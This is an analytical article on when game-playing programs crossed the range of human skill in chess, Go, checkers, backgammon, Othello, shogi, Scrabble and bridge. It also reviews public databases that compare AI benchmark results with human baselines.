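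Later matches don't support the 1997 date. Sonas collected the results of programs on state-of-the-art hardware against people rated 2,700 or more, and found that the latest seven matches had all been tied. In October 2003 he saw no evidence that computers had surpassed the top grandmasters. Those matches involved other machines, so Deep Blue may still have been stronger than Kasparov, but no program repeated its result for more than six years.

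Computers seem to have gained the advantage over top human chess players soon afterwards. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) dated the shift to an event in Bilbao in October 2004. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the Swedish list, as AI Impacts did, but dates the crossing to 2005, with Shredder 9. Shredder's rating that year was 2,808, below Kasparov's record of 2,851, so the 2005 date requires a lower threshold than the one AI Impacts set.

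### Why a program's rating and a person's are hard to compare

The 2006 exit date depends on Rybka's rating of 2,902 being higher than Kasparov's 2,851. But the ratings came from separate pools of players, programs for Rybka and people for Kasparov. Adding 500 points to every program's rating on the Swedish list would not change the expected score of any game between them. Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer arguing with Laight on the forum, pointed out that monkeys who played only other monkeys could easily have ratings above 2,800.

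Comparing programs' ratings with people's requires games between programs and people. The Swedish association used such games to set the level of its list, and had to correct it repeatedly. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists seven adjustments between 1985 and 2000, all downward, which add up to about 280 points. From 1991 to 2000 the level of the whole list was based on 337 tournament games that programs had played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. In August 2000 the association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, wrote that the best programs were not doing as well against people as their ratings implied, and took 100 points off every program. The new level was based on about 100 games played between 1997 and 2000, against people whose average rating was below 2,400.

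Ratings from different pools of human players don't match perfectly either. SSDF's *Who is responsible for "The Swedish Rating List"?* put American ratings about 150 points above Swedish ones, while the version Laight copied in 1999 put the difference at about 50.

Shifting the list by 100 points greatly changes the exit date. Without the cut in 2000, Deep Fritz would have passed Kasparov's 2,851 in 2002, with 2,859. If the list had drifted up by another 100 points by 2006, as it might have by Sonas's argument, Rybka's 2,902 would have been worth about 2,800. The leader at the end of 2007 would also have fallen short, and the exit would have come in 2008.

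Subtracting a constant may not be enough, because the scale itself may be stretched. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the list put the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low, because programs all had much the same strengths. Sonas argued similarly that a program searching 17 moves deep sees everything that one searching 15 deep sees, and more, so it beats that program regularly. People don't look nearly as far ahead, so the extra depth makes less difference against them. By late 2003 the best programs had gained about 200 points on the Swedish list in three years, while programs' average performance against people had risen by only 62 points between 1998–2000 and 2001–2003.

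Many years later, engine testers still disagreed about how much computer lists stretched rating differences. In *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* (2020), one tester estimated that the differences between programs above 2,600 were 1.5 times too large on one list, but thought that differences at lower levels were too small on another.

Sonas's figures allow a rough correction. Programs performed at about 2,709 against people in 2001–2003, 142 points below Kasparov's record. If only a third of any gain on the list carried over to games against people, the leading program had to gain 426 points on the list to match that record. It stood at 2,791 at the end of 2003, so it needed about 3,217. Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,238 in 2008, though some of that year's jump came from faster computers, which the association introduced at about the same time. The correction therefore gives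 2008, the same year as the simple 100-point cut. It suggests that 2006 is a little early, and it does not support 1997.

### Go, where the early record is guesswork

The year Go programs entered the human range is unknown. The first program dates from 1968, and AI Impacts did not know how well it played. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) is the source for the strength of early programs. It used informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, and from a Go wiki. Fotland warned that early programs tended not to enter human tournaments and so had no ratings. The guesses put programs above beginner level by 1987. Programs left the human range in 2017, so the crossing took between 30 and 49 years.

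Records of actual games start too late to narrow this down. The graph on computer-go.info covers well-publicised games from 1989, and in many of them the program had a handicap of extra stones on the board at the start. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, played three Taiwanese trainees, each of whom gave it 11 stones, and won two of the games. The compiler treated the trainees as amateur 6 dan and counted an 11-stone handicap as worth 10½ grades, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu.

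That conversion assumes that one stone is worth the same at every level of skill. The compiler also noted that the human ranks come from national and online systems that differ considerably, and that a "leading program" might be a grade or so weaker than the best one of its day. An error of several grades could easily move the date at which programs reached the level of an average club player by years, though Handtalk would still be far above a 30-kyu beginner.

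The exit is better documented, though AI Impacts needed an indirect argument for it. In May 2017 AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. An evenly matched opponent would do that one time in eight, so the match alone isn't conclusive. In October DeepMind announced a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of

400 × log₁₀(89 / 11) ≈ 363 points.

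AI Impacts reasoned that the October version would beat Ke Jie more often than not if the May version would have won more than 11 per cent of its games against him. At exactly 11 per cent, the May version would be 363 points weaker than Ke Jie, and the October version would make up exactly that difference.

The argument assumes that a rating lead over another program is worth just as much against a person, but in chess it was worth much less. If only a third of AlphaGo's lead carried over, or 121 points, the May version would have needed to win about 33 per cent of its games against Ke Jie rather than 11. A player with that win rate would win three in a row less than 4 per cent of the time, so the date of 2017 holds even if most of the lead did not carry over. Lee Sedol's 4–1 defeat in March 2016 is weaker evidence, since an evenly matched player would win at least four games out of five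 about 19 per cent of the time.

### A rule that two compilers could share

Two compilers with the same records should arrive at the same dates if they follow these steps:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the level as a rating or rank on a named human scale.
2. Use complete games at normal tournament speed against people of known strength, in which nobody chose moves for the program. Count the losses as well as the wins, and subtract any handicap.
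3. Date the level to the first year in which the results would have had less than a 5 per cent chance if the program had been exactly at that level.
4. Where there are too few games against people, add games between programs, but count only a third of any lead or gain.
5. Give a range of years. It starts with the last year in which good evidence shows that programs had not passed the level, or with the first complete program if there is no such evidence. It ends with the year from step 3 or 4.

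In chess, the entry date for a level of 800 then falls between 1957 and 1967. Deep Blue's match fails step 3 by a wide margin. The exit date falls between 2003, the year of Sonas's survey, and 2008, so the crossing took between 36 and 51 years.

Go programs entered the human range sometime between 1968 and 1997, when Handtalk's wins first clearly showed beginner-level play. They left it between 2015 and 2017, since no program had beaten a professional on even terms as late as September 2015. The crossing therefore took 18 to 49 years. Accepting Fotland's guesses would raise the minimum to 28 years, but the two compilers have not agreed to trust them.

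## When did programs reach amateur, expert and champion level in six classic games?

Programs have overtaken the best human players at checkers, backgammon, Othello and shogi, and probably at Scrabble, but not at bridge. Crossing the range of human skill took about 30 years or more in checkers and may have taken only a few in Othello. As in chess and Go, nobody kept good records of the weak early programs. Results in these games are also harder to interpret, because dice and letter tiles let a weaker player win a short match and some well-known contests tested only part of a game. The standard of proof is the same 5 per cent rule as for chess and Go.

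### Checkers

Christopher Strachey finished the first checkers program in February 1951 and first ran it that July, according to the Wikipedia article that AI Impacts used. Nobody recorded how well it played. IBM showed Arthur Samuel's program on television on 24 February 1956, and its share price reportedly rose by fifteen points. AI Impacts took the rise as weak evidence that the program was at least as good as a beginner. One of its footnotes has better evidence, a quotation from Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the champion program Chinook. He wrote that Samuel's program could easily beat novices, but he was writing in 1997 and gave no scores.

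The first result against a named player came in 1962, when Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. The Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes Nealey as the state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the country. Schaeffer corrected this in a passage reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, no recognised master had ever won it, and he had apparently made his name by beating local players.

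The game was poor. Schaeffer checked it with Chinook and found that the position was level until Nealey's 16th move, when he gave up the last piece guarding his back row and let the program get a king. Nine moves later the program blundered with a move that Samuel had annotated as a masterstroke. Nealey could then have drawn but missed the chance.

A rematch by post the following year is less famous but better evidence of the program's strength. Nealey won one of the six games and drew five. Including the 1962 game, each side had one win, with five draws, so the program was about as strong as a good local player. It was far weaker than the best players. In 1966 it played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, the two contenders for the world championship, and lost all eight.

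AI Impacts put the entry date before 1961, so it calculated that the crossing took at least 33 years. But its evidence that programs were definitely past beginner level was the Nealey game, which was played in 1962, so by its own reasoning the minimum is 32 years.

The exaggerated story about Nealey probably lengthened the crossing. Many people came to believe that computers had mastered checkers, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years. When Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding agency why it had rejected his proposal, he was told that Samuel had surely solved the game thirty years earlier. Schaeffer's team started Chinook in 1989, and the next year the program came second in the US championship without losing a game. This result is the first firm evidence of expert play, but it is weak evidence of when an expert program first became possible,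 because so few people had been trying to build one.

Chinook's main opponent was Marion Tinsley, who had lost five games between 1950 and 1992. In an exhibition match in December 1990, Tinsley won one game and drew thirteen. He won the August 1992 match in London by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Chinook forfeited one of those four games in a drawn position. The first six games of their rematch, in Boston in August 1994, were draws, according to the University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Tinsley*. Just before the seventh, Tinsley said he had slept badly and wanted to see a doctor. He resigned the match and the title the next day, and doctors found the following week that he had cancer. The organisers declared Chinook the champion, as their rules required.

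Six draws are weak evidence that Chinook was the better player, because draws were the usual result whoever was stronger. In the 1992 match, which Tinsley won, 33 of the 39 games were draws. At that rate, the chance of six draws in a row is

(33/39)⁶ ≈ 0.37.

Chinook drew 13 of 14 games in the 1990 exhibition. At that rate, the chance of six draws in a row is 0.64, so even the much weaker Chinook of 1990 would probably have drawn its first six games in Boston. The team's *Project Milestones*, from the University of Alberta, attributes the 1994 win to "human frailty".

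In April of that year, Chinook beat Oldbury with three wins, nine draws and no losses. Oldbury was officially the world champion, but only because Tinsley had given up the title in 1991, so a compiler who takes "world champion" to mean "best human" would pick the wrong player. In July, Chinook drew all 18 games against Don Lafferty, whom the team considered the second-best player. It defended its title in 1995 and won the 1996 US championship by a wide margin. By then, according to the University of Alberta, it was clearly much stronger than any human. But Tinsley had died in 1995, so nobody could test this against the best human player.

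In 2007 Schaeffer's team solved checkers from the starting position, proving that either side can force a draw. A program that plays by the solution cannot lose, even to Tinsley at his best, but it might not beat him, since an opponent who made no mistakes would draw every game.

Checkers programs entered the range of human skill between 1951 and 1962 and left it between 1992, when Tinsley won his last match, and 1996. The crossing therefore took 30 to 45 years. The exit date is less certain than the entry date because the match usually cited for it was inconclusive.

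### Backgammon

In backgammon, two players race their pieces around a board according to dice rolls, so the better player often loses. Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University wrote BKG, one of the earliest known backgammon programs, in 1974, according to the Atari Archive. In 1979, BKG 9.8 played the new world champion, Luigi Villa, in an exhibition match in Monte Carlo. The match was to seven points, according to Berliner's paper on the program, reproduced as *Backgammon AI*. BKG won 7–1 in five games. In *Computer Backgammon* (1980), Berliner presented this as the first time a program had beaten a world champion at any board or card game.

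Berliner did not think BKG was better than Villa, the world champion it had beaten. He told Bishop, in *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*, that both sides had made mistakes and the dice had favoured the program. He also rated BKG slightly below himself, an intermediate player. The win is therefore good evidence that programs had reached the level of a decent amateur by 1979, but almost no evidence that they had reached champion level.

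The score looks more decisive than it was. Villa's single point must have come from a single game, so BKG won the other four, some of which counted for more than one point. Two equal players would produce at least four wins in five for a given side

(5 + 1) / 2⁵ ≈ 19 per cent

of the time. A program with only a 40 per cent chance in each game would still do it about 9 per cent of the time. A compiler who accepted the match as the exit date would have backgammon crossing the whole human range in five years.

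Some other machines of the period were worse. In Backgammon Galore's *The Computers*, a player recalls an earlier machine making a move that guaranteed it would lose triple, whatever the opponent rolled next. The account doesn't date that game, so it can't narrow the entry date further than 1974 to 1979.

Gerald Tesauro at IBM made the next big advance with TD-Gammon, a program that used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from each position. It learned by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, adjusting each estimate towards the next one after every move. The first version lost to leading players by 13 points over 51 games in the early 1990s. A second version lost by 7 points over 38 games in 1992. A third lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, who judged it extremely close to the best humans but not yet their equal.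 In 1998 TD-Gammon lost by 8 points over 100 games to Malcolm Davis, then world champion.

TD-Gammon lost all four series, and yet these are the results on which people base its claim to have matched the best players. The dice explain why both can be true. With the doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes during a game, the result of one game has a standard deviation of roughly three points. Over 100 games that comes to about 30 points, so a deficit of 8 could easily be luck. Suppose a program were better than the champion by a tenth of a point per game. For that lead to stand two standard errors above zero, the two would have to play

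(2 × 3 / 0.1)² = 3,600 games.

No champion has time for that. Backgammon players have a better method: they grade the moves instead of the results. A strong program plays on from a position thousands of times after each possible move, which averages out the luck and shows how many points each mistake loses on average. Tesauro later had the Davis games graded this way, and found that TD-Gammon had lost far fewer points through mistakes than Davis. The grading program was also a neural network and might misjudge some of the same positions as TD-Gammon, but its grades are still more informative than the match scores.

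On this evidence, programs entered the human range between 1974 and 1979 and left it between about 1993, when Robertie gave his verdict, and 1998, when the Davis series was played. The crossing therefore took 14 to 24 years. The exit date depends on accepting one program's evaluation of another.

### Othello

Othello has no dice, and the program's final win was overwhelming, but the match came so late that it is hard to tell from it when programs first reached champion level. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any enemy discs they trap in a line, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. The game was new in the 1970s, and programs for it appeared by about 1977. In 1980 a program called The Moor won a game against the world champion, Hiroshi Inoue. One win doesn't establish that the program played at champion level, but a beginner probably couldn't have beaten him,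 so programs had entered the human range by then.

Paul Rosenbloom's 1982 paper on the program Iago already had "world-championship-level" in its title. In 1989 another program, Bill, beat the highest-rated American player by 56 discs to 8, again in a single game, but nobody arranged a proper match against a champion.

Michael Buro's Othello program Logistello played six games against Takeshi Murakami in Princeton from 4 to 7 August 1997 and won them all. *About the players* records that Murakami had won both the Japanese and the world championship in 1996. The conditions were good for him. The *Match Rules* gave each side two hours per game, and he could prepare by studying hundreds of Logistello's earlier games, which were public. *Frequently asked questions about the match* contrasts this with Deep Blue's match three months before, when Kasparov had almost nothing to study. Logistello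 ran on an ordinary Pentium Pro, according to *Othello man machine match* (Althoefer, 1997), which also gives the disc counts for the first three games as 48–16, 48–16 and 38–26.

If Logistello and Murakami had been equally strong, and ignoring draws, Logistello would have had a 1 in 64 chance (1.6 per cent) of winning all six games. Its result therefore meets the 5 per cent standard, which Deep Blue's match did not. A player needs about a 61 per cent chance of winning each game to have even a 5 per cent chance of winning six in a row, so Logistello was probably at least 75 Elo points ahead of Murakami. A few days earlier, it had beaten Tetsuya Nakajima, the holder of Japan's Meijin title, in both of their games, played at 30 minutes a side (University of Alberta, *Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello*, 1997).

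Logistello won so easily that a program had probably passed the best humans before that summer, and this may have happened five, ten or even fifteen years earlier. Programs took about five years to cross the human range in Othello if Rosenbloom's title was accurate, or between 17 and 20 if Logistello was the first to pass the champions. The recorded games don't show which is right, so the crossing time has an upper limit of 20 years but no useful lower limit.

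Othello also had fewer serious players than chess or shogi. Murakami (2000), in *Othello*, recalls that when he took up the game in 1981, everyone around him thought it was for children. If more people had devoted their lives to it, the best human play might have been stronger and programs' exit from the human range later. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa reported solving the game and finding that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. This doesn't affect the exit date, because Othello programs had already been superhuman for at least 26 years.

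### Shogi

Shogi, or Japanese chess, has the opposite problem. We can date closely when programs left the range of human skill, but hardly anyone recorded when they entered it. Players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so there are many more possible moves than in chess and the board never empties. Shogi programs have existed since about 1974 and were weak for a long time. An early firm result against strong amateurs came in 2005, when the program Gekisashi reached the last sixteen of a national amateur championship. That is so far above a beginner's level that programs must have entered the human range much earlier, perhaps by decades.

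From 2010, shogi had a series of public matches against professionals:

- In October 2010 Akara, a system in which four programs voted on each move, beat Ichiyo Shimizu, one of the leading women professionals.
- In 2012 Bonkras beat Kunio Yonenaga, a former champion who had retired.
- On 30 March 2013 Ponanza beat Shinichi Sato. It was the first time an active professional had lost to a computer in a public match, according to The Japan Times (2013). There was no handicap, and Sato had the better position until he began to make mistakes in the middle of the game.
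- In April and May 2017 Ponanza won both games of a match against Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi, as Wikipedia's *Amahiko Satō* records.

Shinichi Sato's game was one of five between professionals and the top programs of the previous year. The programs won three, lost one and drew one. Two years later, the professionals won a similar contest 3–2. They had been able to practise against the exact versions they would face, and one of them beat the program AWAKE in 21 moves with a trap already known to work against it. That win showed a specific weakness in AWAKE but says little about its general strength. In October 2015 the Information Processing Society of Japan ended its project to beat the top professionals, saying its statistics showed that programs had very probably caught up with them already.

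Ponanza's 2–0 win over the Meijin is less conclusive than its fame suggests, because an evenly matched player would win both games a quarter of the time. Ponanza had also beaten the professional Takayuki Yamasaki 2–0 in 2016, but an evenly matched player would still have about a 6 per cent chance of winning all four games, which just misses the standard.

Games between programs supply the remaining evidence. The program elmo finished ahead of Ponanza in the world computer championship of May 2017, and in December DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had scored 91 points out of 100 against elmo, a lead of about 400 Elo points. Counting only a third of that lead, as with chess and Go, leaves about 134 points. If elmo was at least as strong as Ponanza, then AlphaZero was level with Ponanza's human opponents by the end of the year even if Ponanza was 134 points weaker than they were. A player that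 much weaker wins four games in a row only about 1 per cent of the time, so the exit had happened by the end of 2017. It did not happen before 2013, unless some program was better than every professional without having beaten one in public.

Programs entered the range of human skill sometime between 1974 and 2005, so crossing it took between 8 and 43 years. The lower figure is right only if programs were still no better than beginners just before Gekisashi's tournament, which is hard to believe. The crossing probably took several decades.

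### Scrabble

A Scrabble program can skip most of the lower human range as soon as it has a dictionary. The Justice's *Adam Logan crowned Scrabble champ* (2025) explains that knowing more words than the opponent is a great advantage in casual games, but not among top players, who have probably all memorised every word of up to eight letters and so compete on strategy. People need years to learn those words, whereas a program needs only the memory to store them and a routine that tries every legal placement. Even if it just plays the highest-scoring word each turn, it will beat most casual players.

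The date Scrabble programs entered the human range reflects the price of memory more than progress in AI. The first programs, from about 1977, ran on computers with little memory and worked with small vocabularies. In the 1980s, once the full word list fitted in memory, programs went from below an ordinary player to well above one with almost no improvement in how they chose between moves. They still had to cross the upper part of the range, where a player must decide which letters to keep, which squares to leave open for the opponent, and how to play the last few tiles.

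Brian Sheppard worked on that part from the mid-1980s with his program Maven. According to the University of Alberta researchers' page *Scrabble*, for most of the game Maven lists candidate moves and simulates the next few turns many times for each one. It then chooses the move with the best average result.

In July 1998 the Scrabble program Maven beat Adam Logan by nine games to five in a match at an AI conference. Logan had won 24 of his 27 games at the North American championship two years earlier (Older, *Graduate Student Wins Scrabble Championship*), and he won his second world title in 2025. Sheppard (2002), in *World-championship-caliber Scrabble*, wrote that programs had surpassed the strongest humans and that Maven was the first to show it against human opponents.

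The 9–5 score alone doesn't prove that the program was stronger than its opponent, because a given player would do at least that well against an equal about 21 per cent of the time. In 2006 another program, Quackle, beat the former world champion David Boys 3–2. The two matches together give 12 wins and 7 losses, and a player would do at least that well against an equal about 18 per cent of the time. A program that wins 60 per cent of its games against champions would need to play nearly 70 games before its typical score met the 5 per cent standard for statistical significance.

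Sheppard may well have been right. He knew the program's play in far more detail than 14 results can show, and simulation can estimate the value of a Scrabble move much as it can for a backgammon move. But he was judging his own program. If we accept 1998 as the latest exit date, the crossing took at most 21 years from the first programs. If we start from the first program with a full dictionary, it took little more than a decade, and possibly much less. Either way, AI spent hardly any of that time at the levels where most people play.

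### Bridge

Bridge is the only one of the six games in which programs have not beaten the best people. Two pairs of partners first bid for the right to name a contract, a promise to take a certain number of tricks. The winning pair then tries to fulfill its contract while the other pair defends. The bids are also the only legal way for partners to tell each other about their cards. A bridge player therefore needs to be able to bid, defend and play as declarer (the person who plays both hands for the side with the contract).

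For decades, researchers worked on bidding and card play in bridge separately. A 1962 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a bridge program, and in 1970 Anthony Wasserman published one that only bid. In 1998, Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB came 12th of 35 in a contest at the world championships. The other entrants were human experts, but the contest consisted of card-play problems without bidding. That summer, GIB also played 14 complete deals against Zia Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg, two of the world's best players, and lost by about six international match points. A single misjudged contract can lose more than that, so the match was far too short to rank them, but it does show that GIB was well above a beginner.

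Nook, a bridge program by the French company NukkAI, made many headlines in March 2022 for beating world champions. *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* (Brogan) reported that it had outscored eight of them. The event had 800 deals in 80 sets of ten. Nook and the champions each played declarer in the same deals, against the same pair of robot defenders rather than each other, and the organisers compared their scores. Nook came out ahead in 67 of the 80 sets, according to ZME Science (2022).

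Luck can't explain that result, because everyone had the same cards, and if the two sides had been equal, 67 sets would be about six standard deviations above the expected 40. Unlike the backgammon result, which came from a complete game but was too noisy to use, this one is clear, but it covers only declarer play, a third of bridge. There was no bidding, and every deal used the same contract, nine tricks with no trump suit. Nook never had to defend or cooperate with a partner. The robots were also weaker than human experts, and a program could learn their habits because they always defended in the same way. Fortune (2022) reported that Noam Brown, who had helped create the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, raised several of these points on the day. He called bidding the hardest part of the game and said that bridge remained unsolved. A fair database entry for 2022 would read "declarer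 play at one contract, against robots", and it would be wrong to record just "bridge".

The full game still had no such result by late 2026. The American Contract Bridge League set up an annual World Computer-Bridge Championship, first held in 1997, but it only ranked programs against each other. The championship's website lists the 2019 event as the last. Its reports show some of the programs' weaknesses. *19th World Computer-Bridge Championship* faults WBridge5, a French program, for planning as if it could see everyone's cards in a 2015 deal. In contracts for twelve or thirteen tricks, the program began to allow for hidden cards only at the third trick, which was one trick too late.

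In April 2026 a player asked on a forum whether AI had solved bridge, after noticing that a robot called Argine stood third on one of the Funbridge app's leaderboards. The first reply in *Has AI solved Bridge* (2026) was "not yet". The player suspected that people don't try as hard against a robot on their phones, and others asked what the leaderboard measured. One recalled that another robot, GIB, averages in the high fifties out of 100 in English club and tournament play, where 50 is par. If so, GIB is better than the typical club player, even though it makes some awful bids. These are opinions and memories, but they agree with a more careful comparison by the online platform BBO, which tested several robots on 320 deals as declarer only. BBO said the newest, a neural network called Ben, played about as well as the average field in American events.

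New programs still fail at bidding. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested two kinds of newly developed program against WBridge5 in complete deals, with a pair of identical programs on each side. The more cautious kind lost by 1,250 to 1,400 points a deal, and the other by about 2,000. These are heavy defeats, since making an ordinary game contract earns roughly 400 to 600 points. One program lost more than 5,000 points a deal because it kept raising the bidding to contracts it had no hope of making. These results compare general-purpose programs with a specialist. Nobody seems to have measured how far WBridge5 itself is from the champions.

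World-class bridge AI may not be far off. One of the forum players suspected that AI could reach that level but that there was too little money in it. Checkers was similarly neglected for a time, and Schaeffer's team needed only about seven years once they took it up. The years of neglect still count towards the crossing time, though. Bridge programs had entered the human range by 1998 at the latest, so the crossing has already lasted at least 28 years, and up to 64 if the 1962 program could match a beginner.

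### The six games compared

In the table below, the entry date lies between the dates of the first program and the first firm amateur result. The shortest possible crossing is the time from the latest possible entry to the earliest possible exit, and the longest is the time from the earliest possible entry to the latest possible exit.

| Game | First program | Amateur level | Expert level | Better than the best human | Crossing time | Weakest link |
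|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1951 | 1962, level with a good local player | 1990, second in the US championship | 1992 to 1996 | 30 to 45 years | Title won after six draws and a withdrawal |
| Backgammon | 1974 | 1979, despite the win over a champion | About 1992 | 1993 to 1998 | 14 to 24 years | Dice; the exit depends on a program's grading of moves |
| Othello | About 1977 | 1980, one win over the champion | 1980s, from single games | 1980 to 1997 | At most 20 years | No full match against a champion before 1997 |
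| Shogi | About 1974 | 2005 at the latest | 2013, win over an active professional | 2013 to 2017 | 8 to 43 years, probably several decades | No record of when programs passed beginners |
| Scrabble | About 1977 | 1980s, with a full dictionary | Mid-1980s onwards | By 1998, on the developer's account | At most 21 years | Short matches; the dictionary skips the lower range |
| Bridge | 1962 | 1998 at the latest | 1998, card play only | Not by late 2026 | More than 28 years, unfinished | The 2022 event had no bidding or defence |

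## What do public databases of AI performance record about human level?

Since 2017, a digital-rights group, a university, a statistics website and several others have published databases that set AI results beside human ones. None of the six main databases can give a crossing time on its own, because most include only one human score per benchmark and some include none. They usually show only when AI drew level with one particular group of people. By late 2026, two of the six had shut down and a third had no results after 2023.

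### One human score gives one date

The parity date of a benchmark is the date of the first AI result at least as good as its human baseline. With one baseline, the only interval a database can supply is

time to parity = parity date − date of the first recorded result.

This equals the crossing time only if the first recorded program performed like a beginner and the baseline came from the best people at the task.

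The first program to beat the practised annotator on ImageNet came five years after the first contest in 2010. AI Impacts puts the time to cross the human range at three years, because for the first two years programs performed worse than its median untrained volunteer.

The error can also go the other way, because a new benchmark often appears when programs are already well past beginner level. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Its developers wrote it partly because programs had improved quickly on the first version. According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), the best score rose from 62 in May 2018 to 90 in June 2019. These scores start when the test came out, so they don't show when a program first read as well as a beginner.

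A parity date is still useful as one end of a crossing if the reader knows which end. It is an entry date if the people tested were beginners, and an exit date if they were the best in the world. Usually they were somewhere in between. In 2018 a Google system graded prostate cancer samples with 70 per cent accuracy, while American general pathologists averaged 61 per cent. The system was also more accurate than eight of the ten high-performing pathologists who had graded every sample. A database with room for one human score could record only one of these two comparisons.

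### Lists of milestones

The simplest databases give each task a single year. *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), was the first in a regular series on the state of the field. Its section "Towards Human Performance" briefly lists areas where AI had come close to human performance or passed it, and discusses why such comparisons are difficult.

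The 2019 edition of the AI Index extended the list to 18 entries, which do not share a standard for human level. The entry for the team video game Dota 2 describes a program that beat amateurs but had failed to beat professionals. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, a program reached the highest possible score, but the entry gives no human score. The entry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, compares it only with earlier methods. The AI Index warned readers not to over-interpret the results, but its warning was about how narrow the tasks were.

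Some of the years are doubtful too. The list puts Othello at 1980, but the only exact years in the entry's description are 1989 and 1997. It puts ImageNet at 2016, when the error rate fell below 3 per cent. But it gives human error as about 5 per cent, and programs had already beaten that in 2015.

A Wikipedia page has a table of nine games, with estimates of each game's complexity and a "champion year" for most of them. The table doesn't give the year programs reached beginner level. The page also sorts tasks by AI performance into five classes, from worse than most humans to impossible to improve on. The dates when tasks moved between classes would be close to what we need to calculate crossing times, but the editors generally give at most one year per task. Volunteers still edit the page, and by 2026 it included research from that year.

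The table below compares both lists with the exit dates that the fuller records support.

| Game | AI Index, 2019 | Wikipedia | Fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | 1997 | 2003 to 2008 |
| Checkers | 1995 | 1994 | 1992 to 1996 |
| Othello | 1980 | 1997 | 1980 to 1997 |
| Go | 2016 | 2017 | 2015 to 2017 |
| Scrabble | Not listed | 2006 | By 1998, on the developer's account |
| Shogi | Not listed | 2017 | 2013 to 2017 |

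The two lists agree on the date for chess, but it is probably at least six years too early. Both compilers relied on Deep Blue's match, so their agreement doesn't confirm the date. Their dates for Othello are 17 years apart, which is longer than AI took to cross the entire range of human skill in some domains.

### Collections of scores

Collections of scores are more useful, because a reader can choose a threshold and look for the first result that beat it. The most carefully documented of the older collections is *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a notebook by two researchers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. It divides AI into problems, gives each problem one or more measures of progress, and lists dated results with their source papers. The researchers worked on it only in 2017, and the foundation keeps it online as an archive.

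In their notebook, Eckersley and Nasser tagged some problems as ones that only the very best people or human organisations can solve, and others as beyond both. The tags apply to whole problems rather than to scores, so they don't show when AI reached a given human level. Some measures also come with an estimate of human performance, but these estimates can be very imprecise. For predicting text, the notebook quotes Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that people need between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, where fewer is better. Later researchers put the figure at around 1.3, and much higher for some texts. A program that needed 1.0 would therefore be better than people by the later estimates, but might still be far worse by Shannon's.

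The notebook merges data from Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* and the Swedish chess list, so it is not independent of the collections described earlier. Its import log also lists more than thirty object detection results that the software skipped, so the data has gaps.

Papers with Code was much larger. From 2018 it listed the best score on each benchmark, who held it, and a link to the program's code. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) reports that Meta, its owner, shut it down in July 2025, that its leaderboards are gone, and that its address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face. Codesota's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* dates the closure to about 24 or 25 July. Codesota has a reason to stress the loss because it offers a replacement, but Coursera gives the same month and adds that the old data are still publicly available. An archived copy can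 therefore still supply parity dates up to mid-2025.

*Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), a chart from Our World in Data, covers twelve benchmarks, from handwriting recognition to school mathematics. It rescales each so that the first AI result is −100 and human performance is zero. The scores come from a 2023 blog post by Kiela and colleagues at Contextual AI. Our World in Data last updated them on 2 April 2024 and expects the next update on 3 January 2027. Until then, the chart will show AI below human level on any benchmark where it was below that level in 2023, even if AI has since reached it.

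Our World in Data's data file *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) runs from 1998 to 2023 but has results for only 19 of those 26 years. It has none for 1999 to 2001, for example. A program that passed a human baseline in one of the missing years would appear late or not at all.

Stanford's series is more current. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition, came out in April and has a chart of eleven benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. Each point is the best score of the year as a percentage of the human baseline. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer, the best model completed 66.3 per cent of the tasks, within 6 percentage points of people. If people completed 72 per cent, the model would be at

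66.3 / 72 ≈ 92 per cent

of the baseline. By the end of 2025, models had matched or passed the baseline on ImageNet and two language benchmarks, and had reached or approached it on tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and reasoning about images. They were still below it on OSWorld and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software. The chart has one point a year, so it can give the year of parity but not the month. The baselines also stand for different people. Matching ImageNet's practised annotator and matching a scientist on PhD-level questions both count as 100 per cent.

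The research organisation Epoch AI keeps the most detailed of the six collections. It launched the collection in November 2024 and rebuilt it in February 2025, according to its *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025). Epoch AI was still maintaining the collection in late 2026, and the combined index draws on 59 of the benchmarks, according to its *Included benchmarks*. Some scores come from outside leaderboards, with a link to the source. Epoch AI produces the others itself. It runs most models several times under fixed settings and publishes the full output for most benchmarks.

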